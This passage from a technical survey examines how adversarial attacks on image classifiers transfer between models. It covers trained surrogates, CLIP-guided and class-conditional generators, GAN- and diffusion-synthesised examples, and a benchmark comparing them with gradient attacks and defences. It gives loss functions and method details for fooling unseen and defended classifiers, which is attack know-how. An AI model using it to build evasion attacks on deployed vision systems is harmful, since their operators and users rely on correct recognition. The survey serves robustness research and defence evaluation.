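No network is a good surrogate for every attack. In GAP's original tests, perturbations transferred better from VGG-16 to ResNet-152 than in the opposite direction, but Hashemi and colleagues found the reverse when they ran GAP. Their use of a pixel budget instead of an $L_2$ limit could explain the difference, as could differences in training.

Instead of choosing an existing classifier, an attacker can train a surrogate specifically for transfer. Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack*, start with one or more ordinary "source" classifiers, $F_1$ to $F_N$, and train a further network $M_\theta$ to raise

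$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(F_i(A(M_\theta, x, y)), y\big),$$

where $A(M_\theta, x, y)$ is the adversarial example that a gradient attack makes on $M_\theta$. Each round of training attacks $M_\theta$, measures the source classifiers' loss on the resulting images, and adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the next attack raises this loss further.

The adjustment requires a gradient through the attack itself. Ordinary iterative attacks block this gradient because they use only the sign of each gradient they compute, which a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't alter. Qin and colleagues therefore train with a smoother version of the attack and switch to the ordinary version afterwards.

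This objective trains $M_\theta$ to have gradients that point in useful directions, and does not reward it for labelling images correctly. A generator is similarly trained to output useful perturbations. In both cases, one set of weights learns from many images how to mislead the source classifiers.

On CIFAR-10, with eight source classifiers and a budget of 15, the trained surrogate gave success rates of 90.9% to 98.4% on five ordinary targets, compared with 85.8% to 92.5% for the generator from *Adversarial Example Games*. Against three defended targets, each method had the higher success rate on one, and they were nearly equal on the third. Qin and colleagues didn't run the generator on ImageNet because training it there would take too much computation.

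The trained surrogate's architecture still matters. When Inception-ResNet-v2 was the only source classifier, attacks on a small ResNet trained in this way fooled Inception-v3 44.7% of the time, compared with 79.6% for a combination of existing gradient attacks. Replacing the small ResNet with a simplified Inception network raised the rate to 64.3%. All these results come from gradient attacks on the trained surrogate, so a generator trained against it may not gain as much.

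Adding source classifiers doesn't always improve transfer. Qin and colleagues first used ResNet-50 and Inception-v1, then added DenseNet-121. The success rate rose by nearly eight percentage points on one ordinary target and fell slightly on the other three. On three adversarially trained targets, it rose by between 6 and 21 points. Jin and colleagues leave such ensembles out of their study, arguing that it is hard to obtain several suitable source classifiers and unfair to compare an ensemble with a single one.

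### Help from an image-text model

*GAMA* (Aich, Ta and colleagues, 2022) uses CLIP to train generators on photographs that contain several objects. CLIP is a model trained on about 400 million pairs of images and captions. It turns an image or text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that matching images and texts get similar embeddings.

For each clean photograph, they compare CLIP's image embedding with those of randomly chosen phrases such as "a photo depicts car and bicycle", and keep the least similar phrase. GAMA's loss then has three parts:

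- A surrogate term, borrowed from BIA, makes the surrogate's features for the perturbed image differ from those for the clean one.
- An image term pushes the perturbed image's features away from CLIP's embedding of the clean image.
- A text term pulls them towards CLIP's embedding of the mismatched phrase.

CLIP never receives the perturbed image, so it isn't a second surrogate in the usual sense. Its embeddings only serve as fixed reference points for the surrogate's features. The two models were trained separately, so there is no obvious reason why the same position in their feature vectors should mean the same thing. Aich and colleagues attribute the better transfer to the breadth of what CLIP learned about images and language. The reference points could also help in a simpler way, by giving the generator a definite direction in which to move the features.

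In one set of experiments, the attacker's surrogates recognised several objects at once in photographs from Pascal-VOC or the larger MS-COCO. The attacker had no ImageNet photographs and no surrogate trained for ImageNet's classes. The table shows the accuracy of six ImageNet classifiers after an attack with a perturbation budget of 10. Their average accuracy before the attack was 73.83%.

| Surrogate | Images | Naseer and colleagues | LTP | BIA | GAMA |
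|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Pascal-VOC | 37.68% | 37.23% | 35.75% | 19.61% |
| ResNet-152 | Pascal-VOC | 42.17% | 43.58% | 36.40% | 22.44% |
| DenseNet-169 | Pascal-VOC | 50.13% | 39.17% | 36.68% | 26.12% |
| VGG-19 | MS-COCO | 36.42% | 17.10% | 24.36% | 19.83% |
| ResNet-152 | MS-COCO | 49.02% | 24.45% | 24.84% | 23.19% |
| DenseNet-169 | MS-COCO | 47.33% | 29.52% | 31.97% | 12.04% |

GAMA clearly led with Pascal-VOC. With MS-COCO, it won easily with DenseNet-169 and narrowly with ResNet-152, but lost to LTP with VGG-19. CLIP may therefore help most when the attacker's own images are limited.

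In the same results, attacking a middle layer did not always help. With VGG-19 and Pascal-VOC, LTP did no better than the attack on final scores by Naseer and colleagues. With MS-COCO, it left less than half as much accuracy as that attack did. Aich and colleagues suspect that the best layer depends on the dataset, and in both LTP and BIA the attacker has to choose the layer by hand.

### Which methods still train a discriminator?

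GE-AdvGAN and GE-AdvGAN+ keep AdvGAN's discriminator. GAP, LTP, BIA, NAT, GAMA and the universal perturbation method of Hashemi and colleagues train only a generator, against a frozen surrogate. As their reason for leaving out the discriminator, Hashemi and colleagues cite the poor results that Poursaeed and colleagues had with one.

Zhu and colleagues keep the discriminator in GE-AdvGAN to make the images realistic and don't expect it to improve the attack. The discriminator did little to keep the changes small, since the perturbations averaged about 14 per pixel value, close to the limit of 16.

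### Why a chosen class is harder to reach

An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier can succeed with any of 999 wrong labels, but a targeted attack needs one particular label. Suppose an attacker wants an unseen classifier to label a cat as a fox, and the perturbed image scores 5.0 for dog, 4.8 for fox and 4.0 for cat. This counts as a success for an untargeted attack but a failure for a targeted one, even though fox was a close second. Gu and colleagues describe measuring such near misses by the rank of the target class among the classifier's scores. Here the rank is 2, and a successful targeted attack would bring it to 1.

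The usual loss, cross-entropy for the chosen class, also makes transfer harder. It rewards a generator for any change that moves an image across the surrogate's boundary with that class, but another classifier may have that boundary elsewhere. Classifiers are more likely to agree on images that look like real examples of the class, so some researchers try to make perturbed images resemble the class as a whole.

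*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) applies this idea to the surrogate's internal layers. The method learns how the features of each class are distributed at a given layer, then uses those distributions to guide the attack. Transfer depended heavily on the layer, and was best with layers that separated the classes well but didn't follow the surrogate's final output too closely.

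In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer and colleagues trained a generator to match distributions. In the earlier test with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, its targeted success rates were more than double those of GAP and of their own 2019 attack.

High targeted success rates in other studies are often measured on the surrogate itself. The universal perturbations of Hashemi and colleagues produced the chosen class 66.57% of the time, averaged over ten classes, compared with 52.0% for GAP. Both figures are for the network used in training, so they don't show how often another network would predict the chosen class.

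### One generator for every class

A targeted generator usually targets only one class, so targeting every ImageNet class would take 1,000 generators. A class-conditional generator instead takes the target class as an extra input. Gu and colleagues list class-conditional generators as a separate family of attacks.

A recent example uses CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Research on generative adversarial attacks under black-box conditions*, train a generator and a discriminator without a surrogate classifier. The generator receives an image, its true label and the chosen label. The discriminator $D$ receives an image and a label, and learns to give high scores to real images with their correct labels and low scores to generated images with the chosen label $t$. In the paper's algorithm, the generator learns to reduce

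$$-D(x', t) + \lambda \|x' - x\|_2^2,$$

where $\lambda$ controls how strongly the loss penalises changes to the original image $x$.

The table shows targeted success rates with an $L_2$ limit of 15. For comparison, it includes MI-FGSM, an iterative gradient attack with momentum, using VGG-16 as the surrogate.

| Target | Class-conditional generator | MI-FGSM from VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 47.9% | 99.6% (the surrogate itself) |
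| VGG-19 | 48.7% | 33.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 56.0% | 20.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 49.0% | 8.1% |
| SENet | 37.6% | 9.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 45.3% | 9.2% |
| DenseNet-201 | 43.9% | 8.7% |

The generator's success varied much less from one classifier to another. It had no surrogate classifier to overfit to, but its discriminator played a similar role. The discriminator has to learn what frogs look like to tell whether an image fits the label "frog", and its gradient then moves other images in that direction. It learned this from CIFAR-10 images, so the attacker had data like the targets' own. This would be a grey-box attack under several of the definitions given earlier.

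The perturbations are probably larger than in most CIFAR-10 experiments. An $L_2$ norm of 15 spread over an image's 3,072 values is a root-mean-square change of 0.27. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this equals about 69 on the 0-to-255 scale. If the researchers measured the norm after standardising the pixel values, as they do before training, it equals about 14, still well above the usual limit of 8. Because this generator is designed to make images more like another class, a large enough change could also alter the true label, although the researchers report that the images look clear and show no obvious noise.

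## Do inputs synthesised whole by a GAN transfer as well as small perturbations?

In the few tests that exist, inputs synthesised whole by a GAN usually transfer less well than small perturbations. Unrestricted adversarial examples made for one classifier of handwritten digits fooled others between 1% and 71% of the time, with most rates below 25%. In one comparison on the same networks, an ordinary gradient attack transferred 97.5% of the time and a GAN attack 65.3%. Such rates are hard to compare, though, because a wholly synthesised image has no original from which to take its true label.

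### Searching a GAN for images that fool a classifier

The generator $g$ that Song and colleagues search takes random noise $z$ and a requested class $s$. Its GAN also contains an auxiliary classifier $c$, which learns during training to recognise the class of real and generated images. To find a 7 that the target $f$ reads as a 1, the attacker keeps all the networks fixed and adjusts only the noise. If $x = g(z,s)$ is the generated image, the aim is to reduce

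$$-\log f_t(x) + \lambda_1\, d(z, z^0) - \lambda_2 \log c_s(x).$$

Here $s$ is 7, $t$ is 1, $f_t$ is the target classifier's probability for a 1, and $c_s$ is the auxiliary classifier's probability for a 7. The first term pushes the target towards the wrong answer. The second keeps the noise near a random starting point $z^0$, because otherwise the search might end at the same image every time. Each noise value can move a little without penalty, and $d$ is the average distance by which the values exceed this allowance. This term doesn't directly limit how much the pixels change. The third term favours images that the auxiliary classifier, standing in for a person, still classifies as a 7.

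A second version of the attack also adds a small learned perturbation to the generated image. On MNIST, this perturbation can change each pixel by up to 0.3, the full amount that many ordinary attacks allow.

To test transfer, Song and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained MNIST network using 100 images for each pair of intended and wrong digits. They kept the images that a majority of human labellers assigned to the intended digit (about 85%) and ran them through five other networks. The table shows the share each network mislabelled. The last two networks have certified defences, which can guarantee for some images that no perturbation below a given size will change the label.

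| Network | Ordinary test digits | GAN images | GAN images with added perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, ordinary training | 0.5% | 4.9% | 21.7% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 0.7% | 7.3% | 26.2% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 0.6% | 6.3% | 15.1% |
| Certified network of Raghunathan and colleagues | 4.2% | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Certified network of Kolter and Wong | 1.8% | 15.7% | 37.0% |

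Without the perturbation, the highest transfer rate was 22.9%, on the network that already made the most mistakes. The network that shared the target's architecture was the hardest to fool. Adding the perturbation raised four of the five rates by 9 to 21 points. Much of the 37.0% rate therefore comes from an ordinary perturbation added to a synthetic image.

Even the lower rates may overstate transfer, because the comparison column uses real digits. A classifier might make more mistakes on GAN images than on real digits even when the images weren't selected to fool a classifier. Song and colleagues don't report error rates for unselected GAN images.

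### Does the auxiliary classifier discard the examples that transfer?

Khoshpasand Foumani (2020), in *On the Evaluation of Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Networks*, argues that transfer is poor because the auxiliary classifier's mistakes are closely related to the target's. An image that fools most classifiers would fool the auxiliary one too, so the search would reject it. Song and colleagues had hoped that the two classifiers' mistakes would be largely unrelated.

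As evidence, the thesis reports that gradient perturbations made on two ordinary networks cut an auxiliary classifier's accuracy from 84.6% to 30.5% for one network and 21.8% for the other. But the perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 0.18 per pixel, and might have confused almost any classifier.

Khoshpasand Foumani therefore trained a separate GAN for each digit. A GAN trained only on 6s should produce only 6s, so the auxiliary classifier is unnecessary. Of 100 such images made to fool one ordinary network, 71% fooled a second, and 53% transferred from the second to the first. Khoshpasand Foumani compares the 71% with the 4.9% in the table above, but Song's images came from an attack on an adversarially trained network, covered all ten digits and had passed a human check.

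A test in *AT-GAN* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) counts against the explanation. When Song's attack was run with the auxiliary term's weight set to zero, only 5.7% of the images transferred between two ordinary MNIST networks. The auxiliary classifier could still have influenced the result through the GAN's training. Khoshpasand Foumani suspects that this training also favours images that are easy for that classifier.

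### Retraining the generator

Searching takes 100 to 500 steps per image. Dunn and colleagues avoid this in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* by training a pretrained GAN further against the target classifier. Their fooling loss is the target's logit for the intended class minus its highest logit for any other class.

Simply adding this loss to the usual GAN loss ruined the training. The two gradients came to point in nearly opposite directions, since changes that fooled the classifier made the images less realistic. Starting from a trained GAN reduced the conflict. Dunn and colleagues also multiply the two losses after passing each through the function

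$$s(u) = \begin{cases} 1 + e^{u} & \text{if } u \leq 0 \\ 2 + u & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and use the product in only a tenth of the training steps on MNIST. The other steps use the GAN loss alone. If the intended class leads by 3, the fooling loss contributes a factor of 5. At a tie the factor is 2, and once another class leads by 3 it is 1.05, so the generator gains little by fooling the target more decisively. That protects the realism of the images, but it may hurt transfer, as AdvGAN's fooling loss may, by leaving many of them just past the target's decision boundary.

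The researchers made about 20,000 untargeted examples for each of six MNIST classifiers and tested each set on the other five. The classifiers were WK, a certified network by Wong and Kolter; A to D, certified networks from the MixTrain project; and a simple network without a defence.

| Classifier tested | Made for WK | Made for A | Made for B | Made for C | Made for D | Made for Simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
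| WK | – | 19.5% | 5.2% | 25.8% | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| A | 20.2% | – | 4.8% | 47.6% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| B | 18.4% | 14.1% | – | 13.9% | 9.4% | 2.6% |
| C | 9.0% | 13.3% | 1.6% | – | 4.3% | 1.3% |
| D | 60.7% | 55.2% | 57.8% | 67.8% | – | 48.0% |
| Simple | 16.8% | 4.7% | 2.6% | 12.1% | 1.7% | – |

Network D mislabelled about half or more of the images in every set, even the set made for the simple network, whose images rarely fooled any other network. D probably misclassifies many GAN images whatever their purpose. Excluding D as a target, the average transfer rate is 10.7%. Dunn and colleagues conclude that transfer may depend more on the networks than on how the images are generated.

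They also retrained BigGAN, a large GAN for photographs, against an ImageNet classifier. Its images fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time within 40 training steps, but the transfer test covers only MNIST.

AT-GAN retrains a generator too, with a different safeguard. Wang and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original generator and give both networks the same noise. The retrained generator $G'$ learns to reduce

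$$\alpha\, \ell(f(G'(z,y)), t) + \beta\, \|G(z,y) + \rho - G'(z,y)\|_2,$$

where $G$ is the frozen copy, $y$ the intended class, $t$ the wrong class and $\rho$ a little random noise. Each adversarial image therefore stays near an ordinary GAN image. Dunn and colleagues object that this prevents the generator from producing truly unrestricted examples. In effect, AT-GAN perturbs synthetic images, without a fixed budget.

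Wang and colleagues made adversarial examples on one network, Model A, and tested them on another, Model C, which they trained in four ways. The gradient attacks, FGSM and PGD, had perturbation budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images in the same format as MNIST.

| Dataset | Training of Model C | FGSM | PGD | Song's attack | AT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
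| MNIST | ordinary | 46.7% | 97.5% | 5.7% | 65.3% |
| MNIST | adversarial | 4.2% | 6.5% | 3.8% | 24.6% |
| MNIST | adversarial, examples from several networks | 1.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 27.9% |
| MNIST | adversarial, iterative attacks | 4.6% | 4.1% | 3.2% | 17.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ordinary | 68.9% | 84.7% | 38.1% | 58.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | adversarial | 23.1% | 27.6% | 32.9% | 22.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | adversarial, examples from several networks | 20.8% | 39.6% | 31.3% | 32.0% |
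| Fashion-MNIST | adversarial, iterative attacks | 14.8% | 14.6% | 31.4% | 15.2% |

PGD had by far the highest success rates on ordinary networks. AT-GAN did best on the adversarially trained MNIST networks, which had learned to resist perturbations of real digits, but it had no such lead on Fashion-MNIST. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher Fashion-MNIST rates of other attacks to their less realistic images, which they say fool classifiers more often. Unrealistic images could also explain AT-GAN's results on MNIST, because Wang and colleagues judge success by the label they gave the generator, not by the digit people see.

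### What counts as success without an original

A GAN set to generate a 3 may produce an image that looks more like an 8, and a classifier that labels it "8" is then correct. Suppose an attacker has 100 images that should show a 3, all of which fool the surrogate. The table shows invented results for a second classifier.

| What people see | Images | Second classifier answers "3" | Second classifier answers something else |
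|---|---|---|---|
| A 3 | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| Another digit, or nothing legible | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The transfer rate is 17 out of 100 when measured against the intended label, but 5 out of 80, or about 6%, among the images that people read as a 3. AT-GAN's figures use the first method, and Song's transfer table uses the second. Dunn and colleagues mention no human filter for their transfer table.

The 80 in this example is realistic. When Dunn and colleagues asked people to label untargeted images that fooled the WK network, 80% showed the intended digit. For a GAN without the extra training, the share was 66%, so about a third of its apparent successes did not show the intended digit. They also cite a digit generator by Sharif and colleagues whose success rate fell from 8.34% to 0.83% after a filter removed digits that people would probably not understand.

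Human labelling also changes what the main success rates measure. Song and colleagues report 88.8% against Kolter and Wong's network, which is the share of test images that people assigned to the intended digit. Every one of those images had already fooled the network. An ordinary attack success rate includes failed attempts in its total, so 88.8% is not comparable with, say, AdvGAN's 97.9%.

The same problem affects two of Khoshpasand Foumani's results. The thesis gives success rates of 73.8% and 85.7% for black-box attacks on two defended MNIST classifiers. The attacker made examples on an ordinary network and kept only those that also fooled the defended classifier, which required querying it. Three people then labelled the examples that were kept. The percentages are the share of those examples that were valid, so they don't measure how often examples transferred.

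A fairer comparison fixes the success rate and measures how visible each attack is. Song and colleagues raised PGD's perturbation limit to 0.31 and 0.2 for the two certified networks, respectively, so that it fooled them about as often as their own attack did. People who saw an adversarial image beside a real one picked out the PGD image 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, and the GAN image 76.8% and 78.2% of the time. The GAN images were harder to spot, but people still identified them far more often than the 50% expected by chance.

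The need for human labels also limits which datasets researchers can use. Song and colleagues chose to classify digits and the gender of faces because other tasks are more ambiguous. Khoshpasand Foumani skipped the human check on Fashion-MNIST, where people label only 83.5% of ordinary images correctly.

Hu and Pang (2025), in *Fooling machine learning models*, avoid the question of the true label by generating faces, for which the target classifier has no class. They search the latent space (the noise inputs) of StyleGAN, a GAN for realistic images, until it produces a human or cartoon face that the target classifies as the attacker's chosen class, such as airplane. Any classification of a face is wrong, but only the chosen class counts as success. Their black-box attack had average success rates of 62% to 97%, depending on the target and the type of face. These rates are not evidence of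 transfer, because the attack uses no surrogate and instead makes up to 25,000 queries per image.

### From GANs to diffusion models

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs in recent unrestricted transfer attacks on photographs. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes five earlier diffusion-based attacks, including ACA, DiffAttack and VENOM, and adds its own. The new attack encodes a real photograph, partly turns the code into noise, alters its coarse structure to mislead a surrogate, and removes the noise to get the adversarial image.

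Song and colleagues applied the term "unrestricted" to images synthesised without an original, whereas IDATA applies it to real photographs altered with no limit on how much the pixels may change. IDATA's success is therefore weak evidence about whether images synthesised from scratch transfer.

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) uses the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, but not its diffusion process, and it involves no GAN. The encoder compresses a photograph into a latent code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. Over 150 steps, the attack changes the code to raise a surrogate's loss on randomly resized and cropped versions of the decoded image.

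With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the examples fooled eight other ImageNet classifiers between 71.3% and 96.3% of the time. Shaar and colleagues argue that the decoder tends to produce smooth, large-scale changes, which are more likely to affect different architectures.

The changes are also large. The attack has a nominal budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, but only a penalty enforces it, so changes can exceed it. The reported image quality implies a typical root-mean-square change of about 20. Encoding and decoding a photograph without any attack already produces a change of about 13. In a small study, eight people judged 19.0% of the adversarial images to be unmodified, compared with 91.5% of clean photographs and 57.0% of DiffAttack's images.

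Shaar and colleagues smooth the change to the latent code every ten steps to limit visible damage. Without smoothing, the average success rate, which includes ResNet-50 itself, rose from 89.9% to 98.2%, and the typical change grew to about 26.

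## How do GAN attacks compare with gradient attacks, and which defences stop them?

The best generators fool unseen classifiers more often than basic gradient attacks do, but less often than the best recent gradient attacks. In a 2026 benchmark, the strongest generator had an average success rate of 75.1%, compared with 38.3% for a standard iterative attack and 91.2% for the strongest attack overall. An adversarially trained classifier in the benchmark seems to have resisted the generators almost completely, while filters that try to clean the image were less reliable.

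### One benchmark for both kinds of attack

Wang and colleagues tested dozens of attacks on the same 1,000 photographs with a budget of 16. The default surrogate was ResNet-50. The targets were ResNet-50 itself, three other convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), four vision transformers and five defences.

The standard gradient attack in the benchmark is MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to I-FGSM. At each step, it combines the new gradient with the earlier ones:

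$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x \ell(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x \ell(f(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

$\mu$ controls how much of the earlier gradients carries over, so directions that recur build up and those that reverse from step to step cancel out. The attack takes ten steps of size $\alpha = 1.6$, so a pixel that moves the same way every time changes by 16, the full perturbation budget.

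Later gradient attacks add further techniques:

- SSM makes the random changes to wave patterns that GE-AdvGAN later borrowed.
- MEF looks for a perturbation in a flat region of the loss, where small further changes would not undo the attack.
- DRA first fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients better reflect the distribution of real images.
- OPS combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image.

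The table shows average success rates for these attacks and five generators. Two of the generators are new here. ADA shifts the surrogate's attention away from the parts of the image it normally relies on, and DSVA disrupts the features of two transformers trained on unlabelled images. The convolutional column excludes ResNet-50 because the gradient attacks had full access to it, but the overall average includes it.

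| Attack | 3 convolutional networks | 4 transformers | 5 defences | All 13 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP (generator) | 99.0% | 78.9% | 52.7% | 75.1% |
| Cross-domain attack (generator) | 97.8% | 60.8% | 54.3% | 69.6% |
| DSVA (generator) | 90.0% | 53.0% | 42.1% | 58.5% |
| GE-AdvGAN (generator) | 86.7% | 23.8% | 51.2% | 52.2% |
| ADA (generator) | 82.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 44.1% |
| I-FGSM | 29.3% | 12.3% | 24.6% | 27.7% |
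| MI-FGSM | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% | 38.3% |
| SSM | 86.1% | 67.8% | 53.1% | 68.7% |
| MEF | 93.6% | 81.6% | 60.3% | 77.5% |
| DRA | 96.5% | 82.0% | 82.3% | 86.4% |
| OPS | 98.7% | 94.8% | 82.0% | 91.2% |

All five generators beat MI-FGSM on average. Against the three convolutional networks, LTP did slightly better than OPS. The five attacks with a higher overall average than LTP all optimise each image separately.

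The type of target matters more for some generators than for others. GE-AdvGAN succeeded 90.1% of the time on VGG-16 but only 18.1% on ViT and 12.1% on PiT, both transformers. Its average on transformers was only one percentage point above MI-FGSM's, so its advantage over that attack is almost entirely on convolutional networks and defences. LTP had a much smaller gap between target types, but it also did far better on Visformer (98.4%) than on ViT (53.5%).

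LTP's 78.9% on transformers is far higher than its result in tests by Nakka and Alahi, where it fooled seven transformers only 15.5% of the time on average. Those tests used a smaller budget of 10, a VGG-16 surrogate and different transformers. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap, so the higher figure doesn't show that LTP works well on transformers in general.

### Which surrogate did the generators have?

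The comparison is only fair if the generators and the gradient attacks used the same surrogate. Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the surrogate "unless specified", and their tables for most gradient attacks also list it. The table for generators lists no surrogate, and its results suggest that some generators were trained against a different network.

An attack normally works best on its own surrogate. MI-FGSM fooled ResNet-50 99.9% of the time and VGG-16 57.9% of the time. Three generators had the opposite pattern:

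| Generator | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| GE-AdvGAN | 68.1% | 90.1% |
| ADA | 71.7% | 89.4% |
| DSVA | 68.0% | 90.3% |

DSVA's loss uses features from the two transformers rather than from ResNet-50, which explains its result. Elsewhere in the benchmark, four attacks based on convolutional networks used specially trained surrogates instead of the standard ResNet-50, and all four did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, by 12 to 21 points. GE-AdvGAN and ADA therefore look like attacks made on a network other than the standard ResNet-50.

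This is not conclusive, because a generator can also fail to learn to fool its own surrogate, as AdvGAN did in several of the tests described earlier. The surrogate may also have been a ResNet-50 with different weights. Wang and colleagues note that the newer public weights for this family were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust. A generator trained on the older weights might therefore struggle against the newer ones.

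It is also unclear which generator the benchmark used for the cross-domain attack. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer and colleagues trained generators against VGG-16, VGG-19, Inception-v3, ResNet-152 and an X-ray classifier, but not ResNet-50. The benchmark must therefore have used either a newly trained generator or one trained against a different surrogate.

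Earlier results that Wang, Yin and colleagues (2024) published with *TransferAttack*, the benchmark's software, show how much this can matter. Most of the gradient attacks in that version used ResNet-18 as the surrogate. The table compares average success rates on the four transformers, which have the same names in both versions.

| Attack | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| LTP | 74.2% | 78.9% |
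| Cross-domain attack | 25.6% | 60.8% |
| GE-AdvGAN | 17.0% | 23.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 29.3% | 22.8% |

In 2024 the cross-domain attack did slightly worse than MI-FGSM on transformers, but in 2026 it did almost three times as well. The photographs and the default surrogate both changed between the versions, but MI-FGSM's average fell, so the targets did not simply become easier to fool. The most likely explanation is that the two versions used different cross-domain generators. LTP's lead over MI-FGSM is more reliable because it was large both times.

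### What else differs between the two kinds of attack

Generators also need training data, whereas a gradient attack needs only a surrogate and the image it will alter. Naseer and colleagues used up to 1.2 million images, the whole ImageNet training set. An attacker can easily download such a collection, but it is still an extra resource, as are the two pretrained transformers that DSVA uses.

A trained generator, however, is very fast. Jin and colleagues measured 2,217.7 images a second for GE-AdvGAN+, faster than BIM and MI-FGSM. MI-FGSM computes ten gradients for each image, and attacks that average over many altered copies compute many more.

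Whether the generator saves time overall depends on the number of images. Suppose it takes an hour to train and then alters 2,000 images a second, while a gradient attack needs no training and alters 50 a second. The generator takes less total time only above about 185,000 images. If the gradient attack alters only one image a second, as a slow modern attack might, that threshold falls to about 3,600. For a test on 1,000 images, the gradient attack would be quicker in both cases.

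Wang and colleagues advise against comparing different categories of attack directly, because the methods can be combined. GE-AdvGAN, for example, combines a generator with elements of SSM. In the benchmark, SSM alone had a higher average success rate than GE-AdvGAN (68.7% against 52.2%). Their success rates were nearly the same on convolutional networks and defences, but SSM's was much higher on transformers. These results don't prove that the generator made the method worse, because there is doubt about GE-AdvGAN's surrogate.

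Their other advice concerns details that can change a result without any change to the attack:

- **Baselines.** Several newer gradient attacks did worse than VMI-FGSM, an attack from 2021 that averaged 52.7%. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons. A researcher who tests a new method only against weak or outdated attacks can report an improvement that isn't one.
- **Weights.** Researchers should use the current public weights for ResNet networks, since the older ones are easier to fool.
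- **File format.** Some studies test images whose pixel values are still decimal fractions. Saving an image in an ordinary format rounds a value such as 120.4 to 120, which can remove part of the perturbation. Researchers should save the images before testing them.
- **Computing cost.** Many recent attacks gain transferability by computing more gradients, so studies should report the cost.
- **Range of targets.** A test should include convolutional networks, transformers and defences, because success on one group often fails to predict success on another.

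The benchmark's averages can also be misleading because they include ResNet-50, to which most gradient attacks had white-box access, and two defended classifiers that make many mistakes even though weak attacks hardly affect them. These three targets account for almost half of I-FGSM's 27.7% average.

### Targeted attacks

Generators compare better with gradient attacks when the attacker wants a particular wrong class. The best generator in the benchmark was M3D, from Zhao and colleagues, which is trained against two networks while those networks are trained to give different outputs. The table compares it with TTP, the targeted generator Naseer and colleagues published in 2021, and with some of the best attacks that optimise each image.

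| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained classifier | All 13 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3D (generator) | 89.2% | 32.5% | 0.2% | 46.8% |
| TTP (generator) | 71.8% | 8.0% | 0.2% | 29.9% |
| L2T | 80.5% | 41.5% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Everywhere Attack | 64.2% | 23.0% | 0.2% | 41.3% |
| CFM | 54.2% | 21.6% | 0.2% | 37.7% |

Only L2T, which learns a good combination of image transformations during the attack, had a higher average than M3D. Everywhere Attack spreads the target class over many small regions of the image, and CFM mixes in features from clean images. The gradient attacks took 300 steps per image, 30 times as many as in the untargeted tests, so a generator's speed matters more here. The surrogate is also missing from the table for targeted generators.

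### How the five defences did

None of the attackers in the benchmark adapted their method to a defence. The table shows untargeted success rates against each one.

| Attack | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 40.0% | 26.8% | 8.8% | 53.1% | 15.8% |
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 26.2% | 5.9% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 27.4% | 17.9% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
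| LTP | 41.1% | 29.4% | 97.3% | 69.8% | 26.0% |
| Cross-domain attack | 42.1% | 31.3% | 94.8% | 70.8% | 32.5% |
| DSVA | 42.5% | 33.2% | 72.7% | 15.3% | 46.9% |
| GE-AdvGAN | 41.2% | 36.0% | 73.5% | 59.8% | 45.3% |
| ADA | 38.4% | 27.9% | 1.4% | 32.2% | 26.3% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 85.7% | 93.2% | 86.4% | 75.3% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 69.4% | 98.1% | 92.5% | 88.9% |

The generators' success rates on the adversarially trained classifier, 38% to 43%, were close to those of the weakest attacks. One-step FGSM reached 40.0%, and I-FGSM, which rarely transfers to other classifiers, reached 39.7%. The most likely explanation is that this classifier mislabels nearly 40% of the photographs without any attack, since the attack success rate includes those mistakes.

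Wang and colleagues don't report the classifier's error on clean images, but other results support this reading. In the 2024 results from *TransferAttack*, which used different photographs, I-FGSM scored 30.3% on the adversarially trained classifier, LTP 31.7%, the cross-domain attack 32.6%, GE-AdvGAN 31.1% and ADA 29.4%. All five scores were nine or ten points lower than in 2026. Changes in the attacks themselves would be unlikely to shift such different methods by the same amount, but a change in how many photographs the classifier gets wrong without any attack would shift all the scores together.

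The targeted results, which ordinary mistakes hardly affect, support the same conclusion. M3D and TTP each made this classifier predict the chosen class only 0.2% of the time.

If the clean error were 38%, LTP would have added only about three points, and adversarial training would be a nearly complete defence against the generators tested here. It didn't stop every attack, since DRA reached 70.8% and OPS 60.9%. DRA used the same ResNet-50 architecture as most other attacks but changed the surrogate's weights, which suggests that a generator trained against a better surrogate might also do more damage, though the benchmark doesn't test this.

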